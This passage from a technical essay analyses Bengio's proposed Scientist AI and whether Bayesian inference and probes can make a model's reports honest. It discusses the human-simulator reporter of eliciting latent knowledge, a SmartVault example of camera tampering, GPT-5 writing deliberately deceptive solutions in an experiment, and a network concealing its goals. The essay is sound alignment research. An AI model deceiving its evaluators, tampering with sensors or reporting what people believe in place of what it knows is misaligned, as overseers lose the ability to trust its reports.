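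Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, show that tempering can help considerably in other cases. They fitted curves to points whose true average was a flat line. About half the points lay exactly at the origin and the rest were scattered around the line, but the model assumed the same scatter everywhere. Standard Bayesian inference moved towards increasingly complicated curves as the number of points grew, even though the flat line had a substantial prior.

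Their method, SafeBayes, chooses η by testing how well posteriors based on earlier data predict later data. In an example with 100 points, it chose an η of about 0.4 and recovered nearly the right line. However, the best η depends on the unknown truth, and choosing η by ordinary Bayesian inference left it much too high.

The experiment also shows that bad explanations can produce good probability forecasts. Averaging over many wrong curves gave a better log score than the best single curve, but poor predictions of the actual values. Grünwald and van Ommen therefore regard standard Bayesian inference as adequate when only the log score matters, but it is not enough for a system meant to find the right explanation.

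Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, reduce the power as data accumulate. Instead of treating the data as exact, they assume only that the data lie close to what the model would produce. This is approximately the same as using the power:

η = 1 / (1 + n / N)

N limits the effective number of observations, so even a large set of observations counts for no more than about N. With few observations, η is close to 1 and the posterior is almost the standard one.

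Miller and Dunson give the example of testing whether a coin is fair. Small recording errors make a fair coin appear to land heads 51% of the time, so with enough tosses the standard posterior rejects fairness. They allow for errors of about 2 percentage points, which gives an N of 1,250, and the coarsened posterior continues to favor fairness. If the coin appears to land heads 56% of the time, the coarsened posterior correctly rejects fairness once there are enough tosses.

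With coarsening, the posterior never becomes certain, even when the likelihoods are correct. Allowing for an error as large as the scorer's, which gives 45% instead of 30%, requires an N of only about 20. Thousands of batches then have roughly the same effect as the first 20. The posterior for the thermostat never rises much above 0.64 with a correct scorer, and never falls much below 0.41 with the erroneous one. Coarsening therefore limits the false confidence, but the erroneous scorer's posterior still favors the wrong explanation.

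Choosing the power is generally difficult. Jewson describes methods that adjust it until intervals contain the true value as often as they should, but notes that a single power cannot in general correct the uncertainty of every parameter.

### Modeling the shared source

Tempering is a crude remedy for copied reports. Raising the likelihood ratio to the power of one tenth reduces the combined ratio for ten copies to the correct value of 2, but it also reduces the ratio for ten independent reports to 2. Representing the copying explicitly is better. Scientist AI's contextualization records the source, venue and date of each claim, so the Predictor can learn that one event accounts for many reports.

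The Predictor has to estimate how likely copying is. If all nine later reports are copies but it puts the chance of copying at 10%, it gets a ratio of 277 instead of 2. Records of who forwarded a message to whom would provide an outside check on this estimate, but people often repeat claims without naming a source. A system can also err in the opposite direction, by assuming too much copying and ignoring real independent confirmation.

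### Withholding an answer

A system can also abstain when its answer might be wrong. In the 2026 specification, Bengio and colleagues propose abstaining when uncertainty is large and using safety margins proportional to the approximation error. But accumulated errors can make the scorer look certain. In the bakery example, a system that requires odds of at least 20 to 1 would abstain after 20 batches but give the wrong answer after 200.

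A sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation with slightly different assumptions, can reveal the problem. With 60 failures in 200 observations, a thermostat failure rate of 35% gives odds of 91 to 1 for the thermostat. A rate of 40% gives 3.7 to 1 for it, and 45% gives 45 to 1 against it. If all three rates are plausible, the system should abstain.

A margin that covers a constant error has to grow with the number of observations. If the error may be as large as b nats per batch, the system should answer only when the log odds exceed n × b, which requires an average of more than b nats of evidence per batch. With b at 0.047, even a correct scorer would never answer, because its batches provide only 0.028 nats each. Getting a smaller b requires external data, such as a log of past batches baked with faulty thermostats. An owner with that log could also use it to correct the 45% directly.

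## Whether the posterior can be more honest than the scorer

Outside data that could correct a scorer are often scarce, so designers hope that inference will improve its answers without them. Here, "honest" means calibrated to the world. A network can output a probability directly in one pass, or a program can use Bayes' rule to combine several of the network's other outputs. The two results can differ in accuracy even though they draw on the same knowledge. Similarly, people usually get closer to the value of 17 × 24 by multiplying it out than by guessing at a glance, though multiplying teaches them no new facts.

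### How inference could improve an answer

Predicting effects from causes may be easier than the reverse. How often a faulty thermostat ruins a batch depends on ovens and dough, and is much the same in every bakery. The probability that the thermostat is faulty after six failures also depends on how common faulty thermostats are. Suppose a network learned from bakeries where they were as common as old yeast, and it directly outputs 0.64. In a town where engineers service the ovens every year, the prior is 0.25. The likelihoods of 0.192 and 0.109 still hold there, so Bayes' rule with the new prior gives the correct posterior of 0.37, while the network still outputs 0.64. Bengio and colleagues rely on this kind of stability when they require every future event in Scientist AI's model to share its causal mechanism with some past event.

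Inference can also work out consequences that a network misses in one pass. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a network may be unable to assess whether a conjecture is true but able to assess the steps of an argument for it. If the Explainer proposes a proof sketch with five steps that together prove the conjecture, and the Predictor gives each step a probability of 0.98 given the earlier ones, then the conjecture has a probability of at least 0.90.

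Averaging over explanations reduces errors that are independent of each other. Suppose a system estimates the same log odds by way of 25 different explanations, and each estimate has an independent error of 1 nat. The average then has an error of 1/√25, or 0.2 nats. But if all the estimates share a bias of 0.5 nats because they come from the same network, the average has that bias too. With n explanations, independent errors of size s and a shared bias b:

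typical total error = √(s² / n + b²)

| Explanations averaged | Independent error | Shared bias | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 nats | 0.5 nats | 1.12 nats |
| 4 | 0.5 nats | 0.5 nats | 0.71 nats |
| 25 | 0.2 nats | 0.5 nats | 0.54 nats |
| 100 | 0.1 nats | 0.5 nats | 0.51 nats |

Averaging 25 explanations halves the total error, but averaging more reduces it almost no further. If the correct probability is 50%, the average settles at 62%. A 95% interval calculated from the spread of the 25 estimates would contain the correct value only about 29% of the time.

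Contradictions allow an improvement that does not depend on luck. Suppose the scorer gives "the thermostat is faulty" a probability of 0.64 and, in a separate call, gives "the thermostat is sound" 0.50. These add up to 1.14, so at least one is wrong. The nearest coherent pair is 0.57 and 0.43, and it has a lower squared error whatever the state of the thermostat:

| Actual state | Squared error of 0.64 and 0.50 | Squared error of 0.57 and 0.43 |
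|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 0.380 | 0.370 |
| Sound | 0.660 | 0.650 |

Moving incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent ones reduces their squared error by at least the square of the distance moved. This holds without checking the probabilities against any outside evidence, but the guaranteed reduction is small when the incoherence is small, and the guarantee covers only the nearest coherent probabilities. Training that rewards only agreement could move the pair to 0.95 and 0.05, which is just as coherent but much less accurate if the thermostat is sound.

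### A coherent falsehood

Removing contradictions cannot improve a scorer that has none. The earlier scorer assigns a 45% failure rate to batches baked with a faulty thermostat. With equal priors and six failures in 20 batches, its posterior is 0.41 for the thermostat and 0.59 for the yeast. These figures imply that the next batch will fail with probability 0.41 × 0.45 + 0.59 × 0.20, or 0.30. Suppose the scorer also outputs 0.30 directly and gives the same answers under every paraphrase. Its probabilities add up to one, Bayes' rule holds, and the direct and calculated answers agree. The correct figures are 0.64 for the thermostat and 0.26 for the next failure, but no comparison among the scorer's own outputs would reveal the error.

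The posterior depends only on the scorer's weights and the recorded observations. If nobody has ever recorded how often faulty thermostats ruin bread, the same text and records could exist whether the true rate is 30% or 45%. Any method of inference would then give the same posterior in both cases, and that posterior would be wrong in at least one. Inference can only help a network use information already in its training data. A human expert with the same records would face the same limit.

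Asking about an extra explanation can change the answer only if the scorer's probabilities are inconsistent. For a coherent scorer, averaging over "the thermostat is faulty" and its negation gives exactly the direct answer. The size of the inconsistency limits the possible gain. In the *Latent Coherence* tests, the average gap between GPT-6.1 Sol's direct and calculated answers was less than a quarter of its average error, so switching to the calculated answers could have removed less than a quarter of that error. For every model, the switch helped in no more than half of the cases.

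### The objective that Scientist AI would minimize

Scientist AI is meant to avoid coherent falsehoods by training towards one particular posterior, not towards coherence alone. Its objective J assigns a loss to every possible Predictor Q, and Bengio and colleagues require that:

J(Q) = 0 if Q equals the true posterior, and J(Q) > 0 for every other Q

Here the "true posterior" is the one that follows from the chosen prior and the fixed dataset. Training must not reward a Predictor for the effects its answers would have in deployment. For the safety argument, J should also be an average of losses over individual questions, with a minimum weight on questions about harm. J is specified by these properties, without a formula.

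A Predictor with zero loss would have none of the scorer's errors, apart from those in the prior and data. But a unique minimum doesn't determine how close training gets to it. Suppose J is the average squared distance from the posterior, and one question carries a millionth of the weight. An answer to it that is off by 0.5 adds only 0.00000025 to J. The argument for accuracy therefore requires the further assumption that the Predictor's distance from the posterior shrinks to zero on nearly all the questions it receives after deployment. The proof that confident errors become rare depends on this assumption.

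The posterior can minimize an objective even if nobody calculates it. For example, a program could simulate 10,000 bakeries, half with a faulty thermostat and half with old yeast, and 20 batches in each. About 958 bakeries with a faulty thermostat and 545 with old yeast would have exactly six failures. A network could then learn to predict the cause from the number of failures, without the program ever applying Bayes' rule. Its average log loss on the bakeries with six failures is lowest when it gives a faulty thermostat the posterior probability, which is 958 / 1,503, or 0.64.

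But the simulation needs the failure rates of 30% and 20% as inputs. To do the same for Scientist AI, a program would have to draw entire causal models from the prior and simulate the data each would produce. Hardly any of the simulated datasets would resemble the actual records, so the network would have to generalize from simulated worlds to the real one, and low loss in the simulated worlds would not show that it had.

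Alternatively, training can test conditions that the posterior must satisfy, as the balance loss of a GFlowNet does. For two causal models W₁ and W₂, with prior P₀:

Q(W₁) / Q(W₂) = [P₀(W₁) × P(data | W₁)] / [P₀(W₂) × P(data | W₂)]

Checking this ratio doesn't require a sum over all models. If the prior depends on description length, a program can count the bits. If a program can also compute the likelihoods by running the models, the right-hand side doesn't depend on the Predictor and can serve as an independent check on the posterior. But if running the models takes too long and the Predictor estimates the likelihoods instead, both sides come from the same network. Training can then reduce the loss by adjusting the likelihoods to fit a wrong posterior.

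Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the Scientist AI objective is not very different from the maximum likelihood training of today's language models, but that researchers still need to try it.

### Inconsistency as a loss

Bengio and colleagues describe the training of Scientist AI as the removal of inconsistencies, and cite work by their coauthor Oliver Richardson. Richardson's *Loss as the Inconsistency of a Probabilistic Dependency Graph* (2022) treats a model as a collection of probability statements that may contradict each other. In its simplest form, the inconsistency of the collection is:

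inconsistency = the minimum over μ of Σ βᵢ × KL(μᵢ ‖ pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is one of the statements, μ is a joint distribution over everything the statements mention, and μᵢ is what that distribution implies about the subject of pᵢ. The weight βᵢ expresses confidence in pᵢ. The inconsistency is zero exactly when one distribution can satisfy all the statements.

For example, the scorer's probabilities for the thermostat and the yeast imply a 26.4% chance that the next batch fails, but the scorer directly outputs 35%. With equal weights, the inconsistency is about 0.009 nats, and the best compromise is 31%. The compromise moves to 34% if the direct answer gets ten times the weight, and to 27% if the implied answer does. So the weights determine which number changes most, and the measure doesn't indicate which one deserves more confidence.

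Observations are treated as certain statements. If the scorer gave a batch a 30% chance of failing and it failed, the inconsistency is −log 0.3, or 1.2 nats, which is the ordinary log loss. The same measure therefore covers both contradictions among the scorer's numbers and conflicts between those numbers and the data.

Conflict with data can correct an error about something nobody has observed. With equal priors, six failures in 20 batches have a probability of 0.150 under the correct failure rates and 0.092 under the scorer with the 45% rate, so the correct rates have a loss 0.49 nats lower, even though nobody has inspected the thermostat. But these records cannot correct a scorer that swaps the two rates, so that a faulty thermostat ruins 20% of batches and old yeast ruins 30%. That scorer has no contradictions and fits the records exactly as well as the correct one, yet its posterior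 for the thermostat is 0.36 instead of 0.64.

Other records, such as oven measurements, could expose the swap. This is more likely for thermostats, which appear in many kinds of records, than for a newly proposed cause that few records mention.

The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* makes the related objection that passive data cannot determine the correct causal model without further assumptions. If bakeries with dirty ovens have more failures, dirt may ruin the bread, or ruined bread may dirty the ovens. Two such models can give every record the same probability and differ only in what they predict will happen when someone cleans an oven. The training data for Scientist AI can include records of experiments, which would settle some of these cases, but Bengio and colleagues accept that some causal models will remain indistinguishable.

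Inconsistency is also hard to measure. A joint distribution over 100 true-or-false statements has 2¹⁰⁰ entries, so training will often have to compare a few statements at a time, and small groups can be consistent even when the whole set is not. Suppose a bakery has three ovens, and a scorer is certain that exactly one of any two has a faulty thermostat. This could be true of any single pair, but it can't be true of all three pairs at once, because at least two of the ovens must be in the same condition.

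### Rationales that do not support their conclusions

Bengio and colleagues claim that a plausible-looking rationale that does not support its conclusion must violate the consistency conditions, and that J penalizes it. Suppose the system gives the next batch a 60% chance of failing because the delivery van has a flat tire. Whether the rationale is inconsistent depends on the Predictor's other numbers:

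| Probability from the Predictor | Inconsistent rationale | Consistent rationale |
|---|---|---|
| The van has a flat tire | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The batch fails if it has | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| The batch fails if it has not | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| The batch fails, calculated from these | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| The batch fails, as stated | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The claim holds for the first set of numbers, where the flat tire makes no difference and the calculation contradicts the stated answer. In the second set, the rationale is just as baseless, but the Predictor's numbers support it. There would be an inconsistency only if the 0.64 conflicted with something else, such as records of batches baked on days with flat tires or the Predictor's other answers about vans and ovens. A penalty for unsupported rationales therefore only penalizes those that the Predictor's own numbers don't support.

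The structured format still has a clear advantage over free-form reasoning. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio says that the written reasoning of current models doesn't have to break down into steps like a proof. In the structured format, the false belief appears as a specific number, and any baker would reject the claim that a flat tire more than doubles the chance of failure, though the correction then comes from the baker rather than from the network.

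The Explainer cannot provide this correction, because it only chooses which statements the Predictor assesses. Averaging over several sets of its statements can reduce independent errors, but not a bias in the Predictor.

### Experiments on gains from internal agreement

Experiments show that internal agreement can greatly improve accuracy when a model already has the relevant knowledge. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced a method called internal coherence maximization. It labels a set of claims true or false without using any correct answers, by searching for the labels with the highest score:

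score = α × Σ log P(label of claim i | all the other labeled claims) − number of contradictions

The sum is high if the pretrained model can predict each label from the others, and α sets how much this counts. The contradictions are simple, such as labeling two different answers to the same math problem as true. The search starts with eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the most probable label under the model given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally if the score falls. Finally, the researchers use the labeled claims as examples in a prompt or as data for fine-tuning the model.

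When the pretrained Llama 3 models answered directly, they were often no better than chance at recognizing truthful answers, correct math solutions or the more helpful of two responses. With the new labels, they matched models trained on correct labels for truthfulness and math, and beat models trained on crowdworkers' labels for helpfulness. In another test, the method identified which of two blog posts a man had written with 80% accuracy, compared with 60% for human annotators.

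Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it matched a version trained with production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on math and coding. Another Claude model did the scoring, so this comparison is less independent than the tests with known answers.

The method's own labels worked better than equally accurate labels with random errors. Wen and colleagues suspect this is because the method's labels fit the model's understanding of the task better. If so, the remaining errors probably reflect the model's misunderstandings, and searching further for agreement would not remove them.

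Two failures show the method's limits more directly. In one test, the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model could not have known this preference, and the method did no better than chance. In the helpfulness task, when the researchers removed the check for contradictions, the search almost always gave every claim the same label. Such labels are easy to predict from each other but useless. The researchers measured accuracy, not calibration, so the method's gains don't show that the model's probabilities became more trustworthy.

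Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, had models rate their own answers to grade-school math problems and kept the highest-rated ones. With a multiple-choice check, the relative gain was 7.5% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model, −6.1% for the 14-billion model and 4.6% for the 72-billion model. For the 14-billion model, the relative gain was 1.8% when the check included written reasoning. These models are long out of date, but the results show that selecting answers by a model's own ratings can make them worse, and that the effect depends on the form of the check.

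Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of when internal agreement helps. They define the coherence of a set of answers as its joint log probability under a pretrained model, so the most coherent answers are those that the model can describe in the fewest bits. One result covers a system that also has correct answers to N randomly chosen questions and trades accuracy on those against description length. With probability at least 1 − δ:

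accuracy ≥ 1 − √((2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N)

G is twice the number of bits the model needs to describe the correct answers to all the questions, plus 1.44. With N = 10,000 and δ = 5%, the bound guarantees 80% accuracy if the correct answers take 100 bits, and 60% if they take 400. The guarantee therefore depends on how much probability the pretrained model already assigns to the correct answers. It also depends on answers from outside the model, and with only 400 such answers it would guarantee nothing in either case. For systems that optimize coherence alone, Qiu and colleagues give a conjecture and a heuristic argument, not a proof.

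They also tested coherence without correct answers, using a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and sets of 100 math questions. In each round, the model answered questions again, using some of its current answers as examples. Average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. The best round of each run averaged 45.9% and came about halfway through, but identifying it requires knowing the correct answers. In preliminary runs, the process sometimes collapsed into answers that were coherent but wrong, so the researchers mixed in samples based on the initial examples. On 200 questions outside the process, accuracy rose from roughly 30% to 40%.

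In another experiment, a model with only 0.6 billion parameters evaluated GPT-5's solutions to difficult math problems. GPT-5 had written some of them honestly and others under instructions to be incorrect but convincing. The small model gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it scored each one separately. Qiu and colleagues then took groups of about five solutions to related problems and measured how much more probability the model gave them together than separately. This measure favored the honest solutions. Agreement across questions thus helped expose errors in work that the small model could not follow. However, GPT-5 had no instructions to make its errors support one another. Training a network to maximize agreement would reward such errors, which could make the measure less reliable.

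## Whether the posterior reports what the network knows

A network can contain information that its outputs leave out, as in the earlier example of the oven photographs. Bayes' rule computes the posterior using only the scorer's probabilities, so the posterior can lack that information too. In this section, "honest" means faithful to what the network internally represents.

### Two reporters with the same training record

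*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out the problem of training a network to report such information, usually called ELK. In its example, a building called the SmartVault uses sensors and machinery to guard a diamond. A network predicts what the security camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and a search program picks the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. Some sequences would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera while the video still looked fine. To predict that video correctly, the network must somehow represent the tampering, so people would like to ask it whether the diamond is still there.

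Developers can add a second output to the network, called the reporter, and train it on cases simple enough for people to label with confidence. Two very different reporters would perform well in this training. One, the direct translator, converts the network's representation of the room into an answer. The other, the human simulator, outputs its prediction of what a person watching the video would believe.

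Suppose the network predicts the readings on an oven's display, and bakers label 1,000 cases by whether the oven is hot enough. If the bakers are always right, the direct translator and the human simulator both match all 1,000 labels. If a broken display fools the bakers in ten cases, the human simulator still matches all 1,000 because it repeats their mistakes, while the direct translator matches 990, so training favors the wrong reporter. If a new kind of fault later keeps the display at 220 degrees while the oven cools, only the direct translator will report that the oven is cold.

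Better labels help up to a point. People could tamper with the camera on purpose and label the result, or use AI assistants to understand more of what happened. Christiano and colleagues argue that a stronger human simulator, one that reasons as well as the best-informed person, would match these labels too. It would fail only on tampering that no person understands, which nobody can label. They reject a method once they can describe one plausible case where it fails, so their counterexamples show that failure is possible but don't establish how likely it is.

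Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a formal version. They call an answer honest if the system considers it the most probable. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, every fully capable system ends up simulating the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator, as long as the training method does not favor some systems over others when all of them perform perfectly on the training cases. The theorem does not cover methods that do favor some of these systems, for instance because they use the network's internal activity.

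Friedl and colleagues write that their results also apply to Scientist AI, and Francis Rhys Ward is an author of both their paper and the 2026 specification. In theory, the Bayesian posterior is the only minimum of Scientist AI's objective. But nobody can directly check the Predictor's answers about unobserved facts, so a loss that a computer can calculate may leave the ambiguity in place.

### Scoring how convincing an explanation is

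A scorer can simulate people in the same way. Suppose it has learned from thousands of oven logs that a faulty thermostat ruins 30% of batches, and its activations reflect this, but most bakers believe the figure is 50%. If the scorer outputs what a baker would say, the likelihood of six ruined batches in 20 falls from 0.192 to 0.037, and the posterior probability of a faulty thermostat falls from 0.64 to 0.25.

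Even when a network works as intended, the probabilities it assigns to strings reflect what people write. An observation therefore gets a high probability after an explanation if writers tend to connect the two. A sampler trained on that score will favor explanations that people find convincing, even where most people are mistaken.

### Output probabilities and internal activity

Researchers use probes to look for knowledge that doesn't appear in a network's output. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts something from the network's activations, such as whether an answer is correct. Researchers train the probe on labeled examples without changing the network.

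*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) compared probes with output probabilities on about 1,700 factual questions. For each question, the study sampled 1,000 answers from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and added the correct answer if it was missing. It measured knowledge as the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct one scored higher. The probe beat the best output-based score by 40% on average, with gaps of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

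One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The table gives Gemma's scores for four of the answers.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" when asked to check it | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
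| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |

The model never wrote the correct answer "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked that answer first. Asking the model to check each answer was the best output-based method in the study, but a scorer that weighted answers by the resulting probabilities would give the wrong answer "BMW" 96% as much weight as "Volvo Buses". The probe's scores can't simply replace those probabilities, because the probe gives "Volvo", which is also correct, only 0.08.

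For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the correct answer, but the probe ranked it above every incorrect one. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates. So a better scorer recovers only part of the unreported knowledge if the sampler never produces the right explanation.

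These models date from 2024, and later work suggests that much of the "hidden" knowledge can be read from a model's output probabilities. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, had a model with 0.6 billion parameters judge 1,200 conclusions from logical premises. Half were valid, and the other half differed from a valid conclusion by one edit. The model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A probe, tested on forms of argument absent from its training, ranked a valid conclusion above an altered one 96% of the time. The model's own output probabilities did so 89% of the time, but its bias towards "yes" was so strong that the difference in probability never changed its answer.

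Moving the cutoff between "yes" and "no" raised the model's accuracy to 81% without access to its activations. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage in ranking shrank from about 8 percentage points to 1. This is encouraging for scorers, which use probabilities instead of final answers, but a constant lean towards "yes" still has to be corrected with outside data.

Forecasts of real events are closer to what a scorer has to produce. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model fine-tuned for forecasting, and found them much better calibrated than the model's stated confidence. They also removed articles from the prompt to see what the forecasts depended on. In 23% of the cases where this had a large effect, the forecast changed but the written reasoning did not. The probes tracked such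 shifts better than the reasoning did (a correlation of 0.57 against 0.22) and predicted their direction in 84% of cases. When they inserted fabricated evidence instead, its influence was missing from the reasoning in only 2.9% of cases.

The probes' better calibration doesn't by itself show that the model contained a better estimate than it gave. The probes learned from thousands of forecasts labeled right or wrong. If a forecaster always states 90% and is right 60% of the time, anyone with those records can improve the calibration by replacing 90 with 60, without any hidden knowledge. The experiments with removed articles are stronger evidence of unreported influences, because they compare the same model's forecasts with and without the articles.

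*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred each model's beliefs from many different responses, then tested how well a single stated probability could replace them in predicting the model's other responses. For the best models, the stated probability achieved over 90% of the inferred beliefs' predictive performance, though it did significantly worse for weak models. But the paper inferred these beliefs from outputs rather than activations, so a consistent human simulator would also score highly.

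### What a probe can establish

A successful probe shows that a simple classifier can predict the labels from the activations, but the information may have come straight from the visible text. Villuri and colleagues found that when models write free-form answers, ten features of the text predict correctness as well as probes do, or better. Their logic task is more convincing evidence that probes detect something beyond the text, because a separate text encoder ranked the conclusions correctly only 64% of the time. They also built a maze task in which the proposed answer contains no clue to its correctness. On long paths, the probe ranked answers correctly 58% of the time and the output did so 54% of the time, so the probe found hardly any information about correctness that the output didn't already show.

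A probe might also work out the answer itself. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* checks for this by training an equally simple classifier on the raw information in the prompt. Probes were more accurate than the model's stated beliefs in four of its five comparisons. The exception was the comparison involving a secret word in a game, which the paper attributes to how that probe was built.

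A probe also doesn't show that the network uses the information. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) found a prior, a likelihood and a posterior, the quantities a scorer should output, in the activations of fine-tuned models, but notes that probes can't show whether the models' predictions depend on them. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the predictions change.

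It can also be unclear what a probe measures. In dialogues with Qwen2.5-7B, *Not One Belief* (2026) found that a probe's output changed with the answer the model kept. Such a probe may partly measure the model's commitment to an answer rather than whether the answer is true.

The main difficulty for ELK is that a probe is itself a reporter trained on human labels. If bakers judged every labeled oven correctly, a probe that reads out the oven's temperature and one that reads out the baker's opinion of it would fit the labels equally well. Ovens that bakers misjudge would distinguish the two probes, but someone has to know the right answer to label those ovens.

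### How Scientist AI separates claims from facts

Scientist AI is meant to prevent the problem during training instead of reading activations afterwards. It relies on the separation of recorded claims from facts. The baker's remark that the thermostat is fine would go through these steps:

1. Contextualization records only that the baker said so.
2. The Explainer has to include "the thermostat is fine" among the possible causes of the remark. It can add others, such as "the baker wants to avoid a repair bill".
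3. The Predictor estimates the probability that the thermostat is fine (0.36 after the six failures), the probability of the remark if it is fine (say 0.9) and the probability of the remark if it is faulty (say 0.6).
4. Together, these give the remark a probability of 0.36 × 0.9 + 0.64 × 0.6, or 0.71. If they made the recorded remark too improbable, training could correct any of the three.
5. In use, people ask about the thermostat and not about the remark. With the remark as evidence, the probability that the thermostat is fine rises from 0.36 to 0.46.

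The Predictor thus gives separate answers about what is true and what a person would say. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a Flat Earth Society FAQ that said the Earth constantly accelerates upward. The Predictor should give that claim a negligible probability of being true because it conflicts with most of the other data.

The second step matters most in fields with few direct measurements. Without it, the Predictor would seldom train on factual statements in those fields and might not learn to treat them differently from claims.

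### Whether facts or beliefs explain the records

A separate statement for the fact helps only if the Predictor uses it to represent that fact. The Predictor could instead use "the thermostat is fine" to represent "a competent baker would think that the thermostat is fine", which would make it a human simulator that answers in factual language. The belief is also a more direct cause of the remark than the fact is, since people usually say what they think.

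Bengio and colleagues therefore assume what they call factual latent dominance. With enough data, they expect facts to play a central explanatory role in the causal models that get most of the posterior probability. They argue that the state of the world generally causes people's beliefs, so a model that includes the facts should give the recorded claims a higher likelihood. One fact can also explain claims in many contexts. Facts constrain each other too, whereas the records of two people's claims can both be true even when the claims contradict each other.

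This argument works well against a model that treats every claim separately. If 100 bakers remark that one brand of thermostat runs cold, a single fault explains them more simply than 100 unrelated opinions. But a shared misconception is also a single cause. If a trade magazine once printed a rumor about the brand, "bakers believe the rumor" can explain the remarks as well as a real fault does. A good Predictor would represent both possibilities and remain uncertain about the thermostats. A bad one would use the statement "the thermostats run cold" to represent that bakers believe they do. Only records that don't depend on opinion, such as oven temperature readings, can correct this error. The assumption is therefore weakest in fields where nearly all the evidence consists of claims, which is where the design relies on it most.

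Bengio and colleagues present dominance as a premise to test, not a proven result. They suggest reading samples from the Explainer, checking whether the Predictor's answers about a fact fit with its answers about what people say of it, and testing kinds of statement that appear in the training data mostly as claims. These tests could catch a Predictor that confuses "the thermostat is fine" with "someone said that the thermostat is fine". A more sophisticated human simulator might pass, because bakers know that difference too. Exposing it would require questions about things the records imply but people have overlooked, such as a fault that is visible in the logs but that no baker has noticed.

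In the recorded talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) said he could not completely rule out that the meaning of such statements drifts. He suggested comparing their meanings with those in an ordinary language model. This comparison could show whether "thermostat" still refers to thermostats, but not whether the Predictor reports more than people believe, because the ordinary model learned from what people write.

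Even with the right meanings, the method covers only knowledge that the Predictor can put into words, as Bengio and colleagues concede. They add that its hidden layers might contain conclusions it doesn't output.

### Whether safety requires a solution

Bengio argues that safety does not require solving ELK. He treats the Predictor as a classifier that labels statements true, false or unknown. At worst, it labels a statement "unknown" when it could have deduced the answer, but with enough data and computation, people can trust its confident labels. Future harm is uncertain, so he applies the same argument to statements about its probability, such as "the posterior probability of a fire is below 1%", which are either true or false.

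The 2026 paper defines the failure that has to become rare using a chosen tolerance ρ. The Predictor fails if its output is within ρ/2 of 0 or 1 while the posterior is more than ρ away from the same end. With ρ at 0.02, for example, it fails if it gives a fire risk below 1% when the posterior is above 2%. The definition compares the output with the posterior, not with the network's activations, so hidden knowledge does not count as a failure. If the Predictor withholds knowledge by answering "unknown", the guardrail may block harmless actions, which makes the system less useful but not less safe.

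But when people are confidently wrong, a human simulator outputs their wrong answer instead of "unknown". Suppose 20 of 1,000 ovens have a dangerous fault that the network represents but no baker would notice. A cautious Predictor outputs "unknown" for those 20, so the guardrail stops them, whereas a human simulator outputs "safe". Convergence to the posterior would rule this out if the posterior reflects the fault, but ELK casts doubt on convergence for the questions that nobody can check.

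Bengio and colleagues also argue that a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that such Predictors are rare. They mainly have in mind a network that conceals its goals. Human blind spots could produce a similar pattern in a network without goals, because one misconception affects every question that depends on it.

Critics also object that requiring explanations in human language brings back an old counterexample. Christiano and colleagues examined imitative generalization, a method that searches for the change to people's model of the world that would let them predict best. In the worst case, the best model does not include familiar concepts such as diamonds and robbers. The best model of a bakery, for example, might track heat at a million points in the oven and contain nothing that corresponds to "the thermostat is faulty".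 Scientist AI would still require statements about thermostats, so it would either predict less well or keep some of its knowledge outside those statements.

A partial remedy is to include several interpretations of a concept in the posterior, as Bengio and colleagues want to do for harm, so that the guardrail can be conservative. Suppose one interpretation of "the oven is safe" is correct and another is only what bakers would believe. A guardrail that blocks an action when either one predicts harm would stop all 20 ovens. This works only if the correct interpretation keeps enough probability. The posterior may also include the interpretation "unsafe whenever a baker would not understand what is happening", which fits every case that bakers could label but would block almost any new technique.

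## What happens when the scorer is retrained on sampled explanations

A scorer with fixed weights keeps its errors but does not add to them. Developers still have a reason to retrain it on sampled explanations, because the records it learns from rarely include the true ones. For example, a bakery's log lists the failed batches, but perhaps nobody opened the oven to look for the cause. To learn from such a log, the system has to fill in a cause for each failure and then train on the completed record.

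### Learning from causes that nobody recorded

The standard method for this is expectation-maximization (EM), which repeats two steps:

1. For each record, the sampler draws explanations from the scorer's current posterior.
2. Training adjusts the scorer so that the records and the sampled explanations together become as probable as possible.

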